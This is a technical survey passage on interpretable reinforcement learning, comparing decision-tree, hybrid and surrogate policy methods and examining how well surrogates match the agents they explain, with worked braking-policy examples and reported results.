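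Grid worlds suit single-feature tests better because their features are mostly categories such as "wall" or "door", but discretisation is risky there too. It reduced the return from 0.953 to 0.381 in a maze with a gap in a wall of lava, but only from 0.954 to 0.932 in another lava maze.

Marton and colleagues summarise the losses with Cohen's d, the difference between two average returns divided by the typical spread of the results. Cohen's d was 3.1 for discretised soft trees, and values above 0.8 count as large. They call this "information loss", but the statistic compares returns and does not measure fidelity.

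### Refitting a hard tree instead

The simplest remedy is to fit a new hard tree to the trained soft tree's choices. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for robot arms that carry out several subtasks in a row, such as opening a microwave and then moving a kettle. A tree can't easily control all the joints of an arm, so *SkillTree* first learns 8 or 16 *skills* from recorded movements. Each skill is a code that a neural network turns into several steps of arm movement. A soft tree of depth 6 learns from reward to choose the next skill, and CART then fits a hard tree with 64 leaves to those choices.

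Wen and colleagues fitted one version of the hard tree to all the soft tree's episodes and another only to its more successful ones. The table shows the average number of subtasks completed.

| Task | Soft tree | Hard tree, all episodes | Hard tree, successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set of subtasks | 2.90 | 3.06 | 3.25 |
| Kitchen, second set | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| CALVIN (drawer, slider and lights) | 1.90 | 2.42 | 3.00 |
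| Office cleaning | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Refitting avoids the drop in performance because CART chooses each feature and threshold to match actual choices, regardless of the soft tree's weights. But the hard trees that perform best are not the best explanations. In CALVIN, the tree fitted to successful episodes completed exactly three subtasks every time, while its teacher averaged 1.90 and varied considerably. Removing the failures from the data evidently produced a better agent, which makes the tree misleading for anyone who wants to know why the original agent fails.

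A hard tree of depth 3 completed 3.03 of the four subtasks in the first kitchen task, so the choice of skill can be very easy to read. A neural network still carries out each skill, so the tree doesn't explain how the arm moves or show any joint effect of features on that movement.

### Training the hard tree directly

Marton and colleagues designed SYMPOL to make discretisation unnecessary. The tree is already hard when it acts during training, and each test uses one feature. To choose an action, SYMPOL rounds each branch probability to 0 or 1 and selects the feature with the highest learned score. Neither operation has a useful gradient. For example, a branch probability of 0.56 rounds to 1, and a tiny change to it leaves the rounded value at 1. SYMPOL therefore uses a *straight-through* gradient, which ignores the rounding and takes the slope of the smooth function before rounding, here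 0.56 × 0.44 ≈ 0.25.

A change to the first test can send many states to new leaves, so training is unstable. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount. During training, a neural network estimates how good each state is, but it doesn't choose actions. The trees could have up to 255 nodes but averaged about 50 after redundant branches were removed.

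SYMPOL removes the loss from conversion, with practically no drop in return between training and use (Cohen's d = −0.02). Its trees are still limited by single-feature tests and can perform worse than neural networks. In Lunar Lander, SYMPOL averaged a return of −57, while the network averaged 241.

Marton (2026) argues in his thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, that training all tests jointly also avoids CART's greedy choices. This could help the tree find interactions such as parity, but gradient descent can still get stuck, so joint training doesn't guarantee that it will.

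Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, object that a straight-through gradient is the gradient of a different function from the one the tree computes, so errors can build up over many training steps. Their method, DTSemNet, converts a hard oblique tree into an exactly equivalent neural network with units that output the larger of zero and a weighted sum.

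One simple way to do this is to add up how far the state is on the wrong side of each test on a leaf's path, and use the negative of that sum as the leaf's score. The leaf that the state reaches scores 0 and all others score below 0, so choosing the highest score gives the same leaf as the tree. The scores change gradually with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent works without treating the tests as soft.

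Panda and colleagues report that DTSemNet matches neural networks on tasks with up to 10 actions and 32 inputs, and clearly outperforms other trees trained by gradient descent or imitation. With continuous actions, each leaf needs its own formula, and training only the selected leaf gives the tree's tests no useful gradient. The method therefore starts by combining several high-scoring leaves and gradually reduces the number to one. The choice of tree method made less difference in continuous control.

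### Keeping the weighted sums

Results on Lunar Lander suggest that dropping features does more damage than making the branches hard. Engelhardt and colleagues' search found shallow oblique trees that solved the task, but their single-feature trees failed. A conversion that keeps the weighted sums should therefore lose less than one that reduces each branch to a single feature.

Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, use such a conversion to plan bridge maintenance. The state gives the proportion of a bridge element in each of four conditions, and the agent chooses an action such as repair. After training, they "freeze" the soft tree by making every branch and leaf hard, but keep all the feature weights.

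They reduce the loss from hardening by making the tree almost hard before they freeze it. They divide each test's score by a temperature T, the inverse of β, and lower it in stages:

T(s) = T₀ × (T_min/T₀)^(s/S),

where s is the current stage and S is the total number. If T falls from 1 to 0.01, a test with a score of 0.05 takes the favoured branch with a probability of 51% at the start, 62% halfway through and 99.3% at the end. Only states very close to a boundary still have a real chance of taking either branch. Starting at a low temperature wouldn't work, because the gradients would be close to zero almost everywhere.

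A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes the less useful ones towards zero, so that each test involves fewer features. After freezing, Moayyedi and Yang remove tests whose weights are all close to zero, as well as branches that no state can reach. For example, a branch that requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 is impossible below one that requires x₁ + x₂ > 5. The remaining sums may be fairly easy for engineers to read, because some agencies already combine the condition proportions into a health index. California flags a bridge for major work when its index falls below 70.

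### Explaining an agent or replacing it

SYMPOL, DTSemNet, the bridge policy and the trees of Silva and colleagues learn from reward and have no neural policy to explain. If the hard tree is the agent, its fidelity is perfect by definition, and the remaining questions are how well it acts and whether people can follow it. Silva and colleagues tested whether 15 people could follow their trees, and a later section covers that study. If researchers discretise a soft tree but keep using the soft version, the hard tree is a surrogate and its fidelity needs measuring.

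Marton and colleagues show the benefit of reading the agent itself. They trained SYMPOL in a small maze where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The goal and the lava never moved. The tree solved the maze, but its tests showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had no rule for finding the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree suggested it would. After training on random layouts, the tree contained tests for recognising the goal and moving towards it.

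The neural policies also got stuck in the changed mazes, but the tree doesn't show why. Its return in the original maze was close to the network's, 0.939 against 0.951. However, agents with similar returns can rely on different features. To support a claim about the network, researchers would need to fit a tree to the network's choices and measure how well the two agree in both the original and changed mazes.

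## Hybrids of readable rules and neural networks

A hybrid model combines a readable part with a part that people can't easily follow. In some hybrids, a gate that is hard to read chooses among several readable experts. In others, rules decide the easy states and a neural network decides the rest, or a network turns raw input into named features for a tree. In *SkillTree*, the tree selects a skill and a network carries it out. The arrangement matters because an interaction missing from the readable part is often still present in another part, where the reader doesn't look for it.

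### MoËT: a linear gate over decision trees

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) combines several ordinary hard trees in a mixture of experts. The gate scores each tree with a weighted sum of the state's features, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses these probabilities to weight the trees.

CART can't learn by gradient descent, so the method alternates between the trees and the gate:

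1. Start with a random gate.
2. For each recorded state, calculate each tree's *responsibility*. This is the gate's probability for the tree times the tree's probability for the teacher's action, divided by the sum of these products over all trees.
3. Fit each tree with CART, counting each state in proportion to the tree's responsibility for it.
4. Adjust the gate so that its probabilities move towards the responsibilities.
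5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Suppose the teacher brakes in some state, and the gate gives two trees probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first tree gives braking a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.9. Multiplying each tree's gate probability by its braking probability gives 0.12 and 0.36, so the state counts as a quarter of a case for the first tree and three quarters for the second. Over many rounds, each tree specialises in the states it predicts well. Vasic and colleagues use this procedure inside VIPER's loop instead of fitting a single tree.

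In the hard version, MoËTh, the policy uses only the tree with the highest gate probability. This is always the tree with the highest score, so the exponentials in the gate's formula can be dropped. The policy then reduces to linear inequalities and threshold tests, which automated solvers can check. Using a linear approximation of the cart-pole physics, Vasic and colleagues verified that the pole stays close to upright for ten steps. The check took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

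Much of MoËT's advantage over VIPER seems to come from the oblique boundaries that the gate adds. In one test, an agent has to leave a square grid by the left or right side, and the better exit depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on. For a ten-by-ten grid, VIPER's tree had 21 nodes. MoËT needed only three nodes at every grid size, because its gate split the grid close to the diagonal and its two trees were single leaves, one for left and one for right. This model is equivalent to a single oblique split. The best cart-pole model had the same form, pushing right if a weighted sum of the four features exceeded −1. It agreed with the teacher in over 99% of states, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth 6, and both had a perfect return.

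In Lunar Lander, the best MoËTh model had a return of over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215, while the agent they were fitted to had 191. Both surrogates therefore behaved differently from that agent. These returns are somewhat optimistic because they are the best among many trained models, although MoËT mostly kept its lead when the researchers ran the selected models again.

A linear gate can contain an interaction even though none of its scores multiplies two features. Three experts without any tests are enough to reproduce the braking policy exactly:

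| Expert's action | Gate's score |
|---|---|
| Coast | 0 |
| Brake | speed − gap |
| Brake | 2 × speed + wet − 1 − gap |

On a dry road, the second braking score never exceeds the first, because speed is at most 1. On a wet road, it is never lower than the first. The car therefore brakes on a dry road when its speed exceeds the gap, and on a wet road when twice its speed exceeds the gap. The interaction between speed and wetness comes from the switch between the two braking experts, which do the same thing. Someone who reads only the experts or studies the scores one at a time will miss this interaction.

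### SMoSE: linear experts trained by reward

*SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) applies a hard gate to robots with continuous actions. Each expert has a linear formula for every motor, and a linear gate, the *router*, selects one expert at each step. "Sparse" in the method's name refers to this selection of a single expert, since the formulas can use every feature. The router and experts learn together from reward, with a penalty for uneven use so that most experts don't go unused. SMoSE doesn't learn from a teacher, so it is a readable agent rather than a surrogate.

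The researchers varied the number of experts in SMoSE from 3 to 32. The table shows its average returns and those of two neural networks trained by the same algorithm. The smaller network has about as many parameters as SMoSE with eight experts.

| Task | 3 experts | 8 experts | 32 experts | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,921 | 4,224 | 4,178 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
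| Hopper | 2,358 | 2,816 | 3,329 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,217 | 3,245 | 3,523 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| Half Cheetah | 6,350 | 7,310 | 7,970 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | −6.57 | −5.49 | −4.95 | −4.02 | −3.75 |
| Swimmer | 44.5 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 71.9 | 68.6 |

Vincze and colleagues chose eight experts because fewer experts reduced performance and more took longer to interpret. Three might be enough for some robots, since the difference in performance between three and eight is smaller than the reported spread in Ant and Swimmer. Each expert has one formula per motor, so for Walker, which has six motors, a reader has to interpret 18 formulas with three experts, 48 with eight and 192 with 32.

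With eight experts, SMoSE scored higher than earlier readable policies in five of the six tasks. The comparison is rough because the researchers read the earlier policies' scores from published plots. They list a return of 2,210.5 on both Ant and Half Cheetah for an earlier policy with 40 experts, so at least one of those figures is probably a copying error.

To make the router easier to follow, Vincze and colleagues fit a tree of at most three levels for each expert after training, to predict whether that expert should be in charge. These trees are surrogates that only approximate the router. The router compares weighted sums, while each tree tests thresholds on single features, so two trees can predict "yes" in the same state, and all eight can predict "no".

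The formulas can also be hard to interpret, even when short. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. The policy depends almost entirely on the target's coordinates and the fingertip's distance from it in each direction. Vincze and colleagues conclude that some experts move the arm away from the target, and suggest that one of these builds momentum for later steps. But the same torque can move the fingertip left or right depending on the arm's current angle, so a reader who gets the exact torque from the formula still needs the arm's geometry to know where the fingertip will go.

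As in a tree with linear leaves, the formulas contain no interactions, so these can arise only when the router switches between experts.

### Rules that decide the easy cases

In the next kind of hybrid, an opaque model remains in use but doesn't decide every case. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, introduced *hybrid rule sets*, which consist of positive rules, negative rules and a black box for everything else. One example, learned from data on heart disease, is:

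1. If the patient is under 35 and has a maximum heart rate of at least 178, predict heart disease. Also predict it if cholesterol is at least 234, a thallium test is abnormal and at least one major vessel shows up on an imaging test.
2. Else if the patient is over 40 and the chest pain is not of type 4, predict no heart disease.
3. Else use the black box.

*Transparency* is again the share of cases that the rules decide. Wang chooses the rules that minimise

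error rate + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × transparency,

where the error rate is that of the whole hybrid. With θ₁ = 0.01 and θ₂ = 0.1, a new rule that takes over 20% of the cases costs 0.01 and earns 0.02. It is worth adding if it raises the error rate by less than one percentage point. Like BRL, the algorithm mines candidate rules and then searches by random changes, but it accepts worse sets less and less often.

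The error rate compares predictions with the true labels, so a rule can lower it by correcting the black box. That is useful for diagnosis but wrong for explaining an agent, because each correction is a disagreement with the teacher. If the labels are the teacher's actions, the teacher makes no errors by definition, so all errors come from the rules.

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, count conditions instead of rules and plot accuracy against transparency. The curves differ considerably between datasets. For census data, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, accuracy stays almost flat up to about 50% transparency, with only one or two rules. For a survey on juvenile delinquency, two rules with seven conditions decide 80% of cases, and the hybrid is 90.6% accurate, about the same as the black box alone (90.4%). For data on coupons and on police searches,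 accuracy falls steadily as the rules decide more cases.

A hybrid model can have high transparency and still leave every prediction of one class unexplained. One of Wang and Lin's census models has a transparency of 71.6%, but both of its rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. Similarly, the rules for a driving agent might explain only its decisions to coast.

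They also propose a linear hybrid, which computes a weighted sum, predicts "yes" above one threshold and "no" below another, and leaves the cases in between to the black box. The sum speed − gap would be enough on the dry road, but with wet roads included, the hybrid would have to send some states to the black box or misclassify them.

### HybridCORELS and control over transparency

Hybrid rule sets give the user little control over transparency. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, found that repeated runs with identical settings could produce very different values. On census data, transparency jumped from 0 to 50% at a certain reward for coverage. Their method, HybridCORELS, uses the search behind CORELS and requires the rules to decide at least a chosen share of the training cases. Among the lists that do, it minimises

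error rate + λ × number of rules + β × (1 − transparency),

with β so small that it only breaks ties. As with CORELS, a completed search proves that no better list exists among the candidates.

Hybrids can be built in two ways. The first starts with a trained black box and learns rules that take its predictions into account. The second learns the rules first, then trains the black box with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover. With the weight Ferry and colleagues used in their main comparison, a mistake on one of these cases counts about 2.7 times as much as a mistake on any other. Only the first method can help explain an existing agent, because the second produces a new network.

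The table shows example models for predicting employment, all fitted to the same data. For each method, it shows the model with the highest test accuracy among those with a transparency between 60% and 80%. Companion rule lists are an earlier method that can switch to the black box after any rule.

| Method | Rules | Transparency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
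| Companion rule list | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

The last three are too close to rank on this evidence. On the employment and census data, HybridCORELS reached a transparency of about 70% with no loss of accuracy. On the reoffending data, the rules-first version was more accurate than the black box alone, probably because simple rules overfit less. The candidate rules had at most two conditions, so no single rule could describe a joint effect of three features.

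These experiments all concern binary classification, mostly of people or texts. Some methods for sequential decisions have a similar structure. The 2016 treatment lists of Zhang and colleagues replace a statistical model's policy one rule at a time. If the algorithm stopped before the last rule, the result would be a hybrid in which rules determine the treatment for some patients and the model determines it for the rest. Vasic and colleagues mention a 2019 method that pairs an agent's neural policy with a program approximating it. The program acts as a safety shield, meant to guarantee safe behaviour rather than explain as many states as possible.

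### Why overall agreement says little about a hybrid

Suppose rules decide 80% of an agent's states and match the teacher in 95% of those, while the teacher itself decides the rest. Overall agreement is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.96.

The 96% agreement overstates how well the rules match the teacher, because the teacher itself makes a fifth of the decisions and these match automatically. Those decisions also have no explanation. Rules that cover only 20% of states and match the teacher in 80% of them would also give 96%. Evaluations of a hybrid should therefore report both its transparency and its agreement with the teacher on the states that the rules decide.

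The unexplained fifth is unlikely to be a random sample. The objective rewards rules for covering states where a short condition predicts the action well, so the states left over tend to be those where the action depends on a balance between features. The dry-road policy is an example. If gap and speed are cut at the same k − 1 evenly spaced thresholds, each threshold can have two rules, one that brakes when speed is above it and gap is below it, and one that coasts in the opposite case. Where these rules apply, they always match the teacher's action. They leave out only the states where gap and speed fall into the same interval.

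| Rules | Transparency |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 18 | 90% |
| 38 | 95% |

The leftover states form a chain of squares along the diagonal. More rules make the squares smaller, but no finite number of rules removes them. The figures assume that states are evenly spread. If the agent usually drives close to the diagonal, the rules will decide far fewer states.

If researchers deploy the hybrid, a rule is the actual reason for each action it selects. Otherwise the rules are only a partial surrogate.

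### Named features for agents that see pixels

An Atari agent receives images, and a tree that tests individual pixels would be useless to a reader. A preliminary step can instead turn the image into named features, such as the position of a ball. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, do this with a simple search, without a neural network:

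1. Shrink the image and treat its most common colour as the background.
2. Group neighbouring pixels of the same colour into objects, or *sprites*.
3. Record each sprite's position, and calculate its velocity from the previous frame.
4. Run the trained agent and fit a decision tree that predicts its actions from these features.

They tested the method on agents trained with Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning. In a second version, the game repeated the previous action with 25% probability, which made play more varied, and the tree received the previous action as an extra feature. The table shows agreement with the agent in four of the games.

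| Game | Normal play | With repeated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 93.5% | 84.6% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Atlantis | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Star Gunner | 87.5% | 73.9% |

Sieusahai and Guzdial say these results show accuracy when interpolating between recorded games. They also prove that grouping pixels into sprites loses no information. So a large enough tree could in principle copy the agent, though a small one might not. They grew their trees with the standard software's default settings, which don't limit depth, so the trees may be far too large to read.

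*Shapley values* can show which features matter for an action. They divide the difference between the tree's prediction for one state and its average prediction among the features. They are easier to read than a large tree but hide interactions between features. In the steering example, a driver turns the wheel right if the car is moving forwards and the driver wants its nose to go right. Knowing only one of these facts leaves the probability of a right turn at 50%, while knowing both raises it to 100%. The Shapley values give each fact 25 percentage points, as if each had an effect of its own.

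Even with named features, a tree can have the same difficulty it had with the braking diagonal. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to meet a ball, so a sensible policy depends on whether the ball is to the left or right of the paddle. A tree can check this with a single test only if the features include the horizontal distance between the two.

The SCoBots method, from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024), adds relations of this kind. One stage identifies the objects, the next uses readable formulas to calculate relations such as distances, and the last chooses an action from those relations. In Pong, the researchers found that agents could rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball. People can see this problem because the ball and the opponent's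 paddle are separate features, whereas a single feature such as "where to move" would have hidden it. They can correct it by removing the opponent's paddle from the features.

### When a concept contains the interaction

A *concept* is a named feature that summarises several others, often using a neural network trained on labelled examples. Concepts can make a tree much smaller, but they may hide how the original features interact. The table compares four sets of features for the braking policy, using trees that test one feature at a time. The first tree has an error of up to 1%, and the others are exact if the network computes its concept correctly.

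| Features | Leaves | Where speed and wetness interact |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, speed, wetness | 77 | In two different staircases of thresholds |
| Speed − gap, 2 × speed − gap, wetness | 4 | In the tree's test on wetness |
| Braking distance needed − gap | 2 | In the formula for the distance |
| "Gap is unsafe", from a neural network | 2 | Inside the network |

The last two trees are both easy to read and have the same size and fidelity to the teacher, so these measures don't show that one explains more than the other. When the feature is a formula, such as needed distance = speed × (1 + wetness), a reader can look it up and see how speed and wetness interact. If the feature comes from a network instead, the reader learns only that the car brakes when the gap is "unsafe", which is little more than a label for the situations where it brakes.

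The name of a learned concept may also be misleading. If the network outputs a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, the score may carry information about speed or road conditions that the name doesn't suggest, and the tree can use that information by splitting on the score at several thresholds. Researchers can check for this by treating the concept as a small policy of its own and changing its inputs one at a time. If the effect of speed on the score for "gap is unsafe" depends on wetness, the concept contains an interaction between speed and wetness, and the explanation has to include it.

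## How closely surrogates match their teachers

Many of the surrogates described so far achieved returns nearly as high as their teachers', and some achieved higher returns. These returns show that a surrogate can do the task, but it may choose different actions from its teacher. Even if it chooses the same actions, it may combine the features differently.

### High agreement with poor play, and the reverse

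SILVER, a method from 2025, fits a linear surrogate using the features' Shapley values. It was designed for agents with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Atari games with up to 18 actions:

1. Run the trained agent for 1,000 episodes and use a neural network to reduce the screen images to 16 features.
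2. Calculate the features' Shapley values in each state, and group the states by these values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the state that lies most nearly halfway between their centres.
4. Label that state with the action the agent takes there.
5. Fit a tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the labelled states.

MsPacman has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so each surrogate learns from only 36 states. RoadRunner has 18 actions, which gives 153 states.

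Qian and Zhao measured fidelity as the share of a teacher's actions that its surrogate matched, averaged over 100 episodes. In MsPacman, a logistic model matched 82.9% of the actions of an agent trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, but played poorly. In RoadRunner, a tree matched only 54.7% of a deep Q-network's actions but scored slightly higher than the network. The averages don't show what caused these results.

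A surrogate with high fidelity can still play badly if its few errors come in important states. Suppose a game of MsPacman involves 1,000 decisions, and in 20 of them a ghost is about to catch the player. A surrogate that is wrong in only those 20 states has a fidelity of 98%, but it loses a life the first time a ghost gets close. Bastani and colleagues call states where one wrong action can forfeit all later rewards *critical states*. A mistake can also lead to further mistakes, as in behaviour cloning.

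A surrogate can often disagree with its teacher and still earn the same return if many states have interchangeable actions. Suppose that in 90% of states two actions are equally good, and the teacher's choice between them depends on tiny differences in its estimates. A surrogate that guesses between the two in those states and always matches the teacher in the other 10% has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55%, but loses no return. Interchangeable actions can only explain a return equal to the teacher's. A surrogate that really plays better must correct some of the teacher's mistakes.

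If the errors are few but serious, the surrogate describes routine play but is wrong in the situations readers probably care about most. If most disagreements are between interchangeable actions, the surrogate may still correctly show which situations matter for the agent's decisions, though not which of the equivalent actions it chooses. If the disagreements are corrections, the surrogate describes a better player than the agent. For a Q-network, researchers can partly tell these cases apart by calculating VIPER's loss, V(s) − Q(s, a), at each disagreement. Values close to zero suggest interchangeable actions.

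Fitting a surrogate to more states doesn't remove the mismatch between how often it matches the agent's actions and how much return it earns. *ReShap*, a follow-up that uses all the visited states, reports that a tree matched 78.0% of a Lunar Lander agent's actions and earned 45.6% of the agent's return, while logistic regression matched 73.0% and earned 198.4%.

A similar gap exists in ordinary prediction. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variance in actual costs. The network explained 87%, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. The 8% of variance in the network's predictions that the surrogate missed therefore contained what made the network better than a linear model.

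### A tree and a forest for a power grid

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a PPO agent to prevent overloads in a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The agent chooses among 219 actions, such as moving a line from one busbar to another within a substation, which changes how power flows through the grid.

They collected states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each state, they drew three actions from the teacher's probabilities and stored each as a separate example. They then fitted a tree with at most 100 leaves and a forest of 100 trees, which average 954 leaves each. Agreement is the share of test states in which a surrogate chose the teacher's most likely action. The other columns come from 100 new episodes of up to 6,048 five-minute steps, or three weeks.

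| Controller | Agreement | Mean steps survived | Episodes completed | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 1,584 | 3 | 1,821 |
| Teacher | – | 3,884 | 37 | 4,530 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 | 5,584 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 | 5,581 |

The forest's lower agreement is surprising, because it can represent more complicated policies. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the randomly drawn labels are the likely explanation. Suppose the teacher gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in some state. The most likely action then receives at least two of the three labels only half the time. A tree with hundreds of leaves can fit this noise, whereas a leaf that covers many states averages it out. The study didn't test this explanation, which would require training both models on the teacher's most likely actions or on its probabilities.

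A surrogate that always chose the same action might achieve most of the tree's 78.3% agreement with the teacher. A drawing of the tree's top levels shows one leaf that covers 89.6% of the samples and always selects action 147, which reconfigures one substation. If the full tree doesn't divide that leaf further and the test states have a similar distribution, the tree selects another action in at most 10.4% of test states. Action 147 must then be the teacher's most likely action in at least 67.9% of all test states. Always choosing it would match the teacher more often than the forest does, and the tree's other 99 leaves would add at most about ten percentage points.

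The tree's choice was among the teacher's three most likely actions in 99.9% of states. This is also weak evidence, because the tree mostly chooses between the two actions that the teacher uses most.

Although their agreement with the teacher differed by 15 percentage points, the two surrogates survived almost equally long, 472,802 steps in total for the tree and 472,804 for the forest. Both did better than the teacher, possibly because it was only partly trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, while the surrogates always make the same choice in the same state. Comparing them with a teacher that always takes its most likely action would test this, but the study doesn't include one. Despite its high returns, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one episode that it completed.

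### Verified trees and simulated networks

Fidelity matters more when researchers want a proof about a surrogate to hold for the network too. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied drones that exchange messages while searching for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. They fitted one tree per drone to 100,000 recorded choices, using 50 hand-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target.

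With five drones and trees of depth 15, fidelity was 97.9% on separate test data. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and as many leaves, too many to read as a whole. Limiting the depth to 10 reduced fidelity to 91.2%. Trees of depth 15 that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2%, so much of the fidelity came from the added features.

Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, software that calculates the probabilities of events in systems with random transitions. They checked 18 requirements, and the model met 16, including all five safety requirements. The table compares the model's results with simulations of the original networks for six of the 18.

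| Event | Required probability | Model built from the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe separation throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

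The verification doesn't strictly prove anything about the trees either. In the model, a drone follows its tree's leaf with an average probability of 94% and otherwise acts at random, and statistical estimates replace the behaviour of the surrounding drones. Farooq and Iqbal say they don't claim guaranteed upper limits on the risks.

For the networks, the evidence comes entirely from simulation. Farooq and Iqbal also give a formal bound, which adds the disagreement rate for every step to the tree's collision probability:

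0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2.

A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, as the researchers acknowledge. The trees would have to match the networks in more than 99.996% of states to keep the bound below the 1% limit on collisions. The simulations are much more reassuring, but they cover only the starting positions the researchers sampled.

### Matching actions without matching reasons

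The main objection to relying on fidelity is that a surrogate can choose the same actions as the network for different reasons. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with a minimal example in which two features are always equal in the data, the model tests one, and the surrogate tests the other. The surrogate has 100% fidelity but never uses the feature that determines the model's output.

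They then built a deliberately objectionable bail-decision model that used race and gender, and searched for rule sets that imitated it without those features. One rule set included previous time in jail and missed court dates, which the model didn't use, and still had a fidelity of 98.2%. Of the law students who saw this explanation, 88% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model itself. The groups were small, with 41 students divided among four conditions. The researchers set out to mislead, but an algorithm that maximises fidelity could also pick such rules by accident, because its objective doesn't rule them out.

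Correlated features can hide an interaction in the same way. Suppose every wet-road state in a recording of the braking agent has a speed of exactly 0.4. On wet roads, the teacher then brakes whenever the gap is below 0.8. The score

speed − gap + 0.4 × wet

matches the teacher in every recorded state, dry or wet, although it contains no interaction. At a speed of 0.2 on a wet road, however, the teacher brakes only if the gap is below 0.4, while the surrogate brakes if it is below 0.6.

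The power-grid surrogates may match their teacher's actions for different reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each feature to measure how much each controller depended on it. The teacher depended most on line loads, while the surrogates depended most on how the substations were connected. Since the agent's own actions change those connections, a tree might predict the next action partly from the effects of earlier ones. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that such rules may fail if the same connections occur under different electrical loads. Shuffling can give misleading results when features are correlated, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

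### Replies to the objection

Researchers can compare the surrogate with its teacher in the states the surrogate reaches, as DAgger does. This detects errors that appear only after the surrogate has drifted away from the teacher's usual states. But if a surrogate matches a deterministic teacher in every state the teacher visits, as in the wet-road example, it visits the same states from the same starting points. The comparison then reveals no errors, and researchers would have to start the surrogate elsewhere or disturb it to find any.

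This test also shouldn't replace one on the teacher's states. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Vos and Verwer describe a small VIPER tree with leaves for part of a grid that its teacher often visits but the tree never reaches. They consider those leaves wasted, which is true if the tree has to act, but the leaves still describe common behaviour to someone who wants to understand the teacher.

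Measuring a surrogate's error separately for each kind of state can reveal failures that an average hides. Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts California house prices. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions for middle-income areas, but only 29% for the poorest tenth of areas.

Farooq and Iqbal report that 68% of their trees' disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three neighbours in range, and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. That 7% amounts to about 0.15% of all states, but the trees' accuracy near a collision depends on how often drones are that close. If they are that close in 10% of states, the error rate there is 1.5%, but if it is only 1% of states, the error rate is 15%. Readers need the error rate within each region as well as the region's share of the errors.

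If a surrogate tree replaces the network as the agent, it can disagree with the network and still explain the agent's behavior correctly. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend their tree as a candidate controller, provided that separate safeguards can block unsafe actions. Replacing the network is a good option when the tree performs as well, although the tree can still fail in rare states. It doesn't help anyone who has to understand a network that remains in use.

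### Tests for interactions

None of these replies isolates a feature interaction. Error rates by region come closest, if the regions combine two features and the rates show the direction of the errors. The additive score from the first section, which matched 93% of the braking agent's actions, brakes when it shouldn't in 12.5% of states with slow cars on wet roads and fails to brake when it should in 8.3% of states with slow cars on dry roads. This reversal suggests that the surrogate has missed an interaction between speed and wetness, but badly placed thresholds could also cause it.

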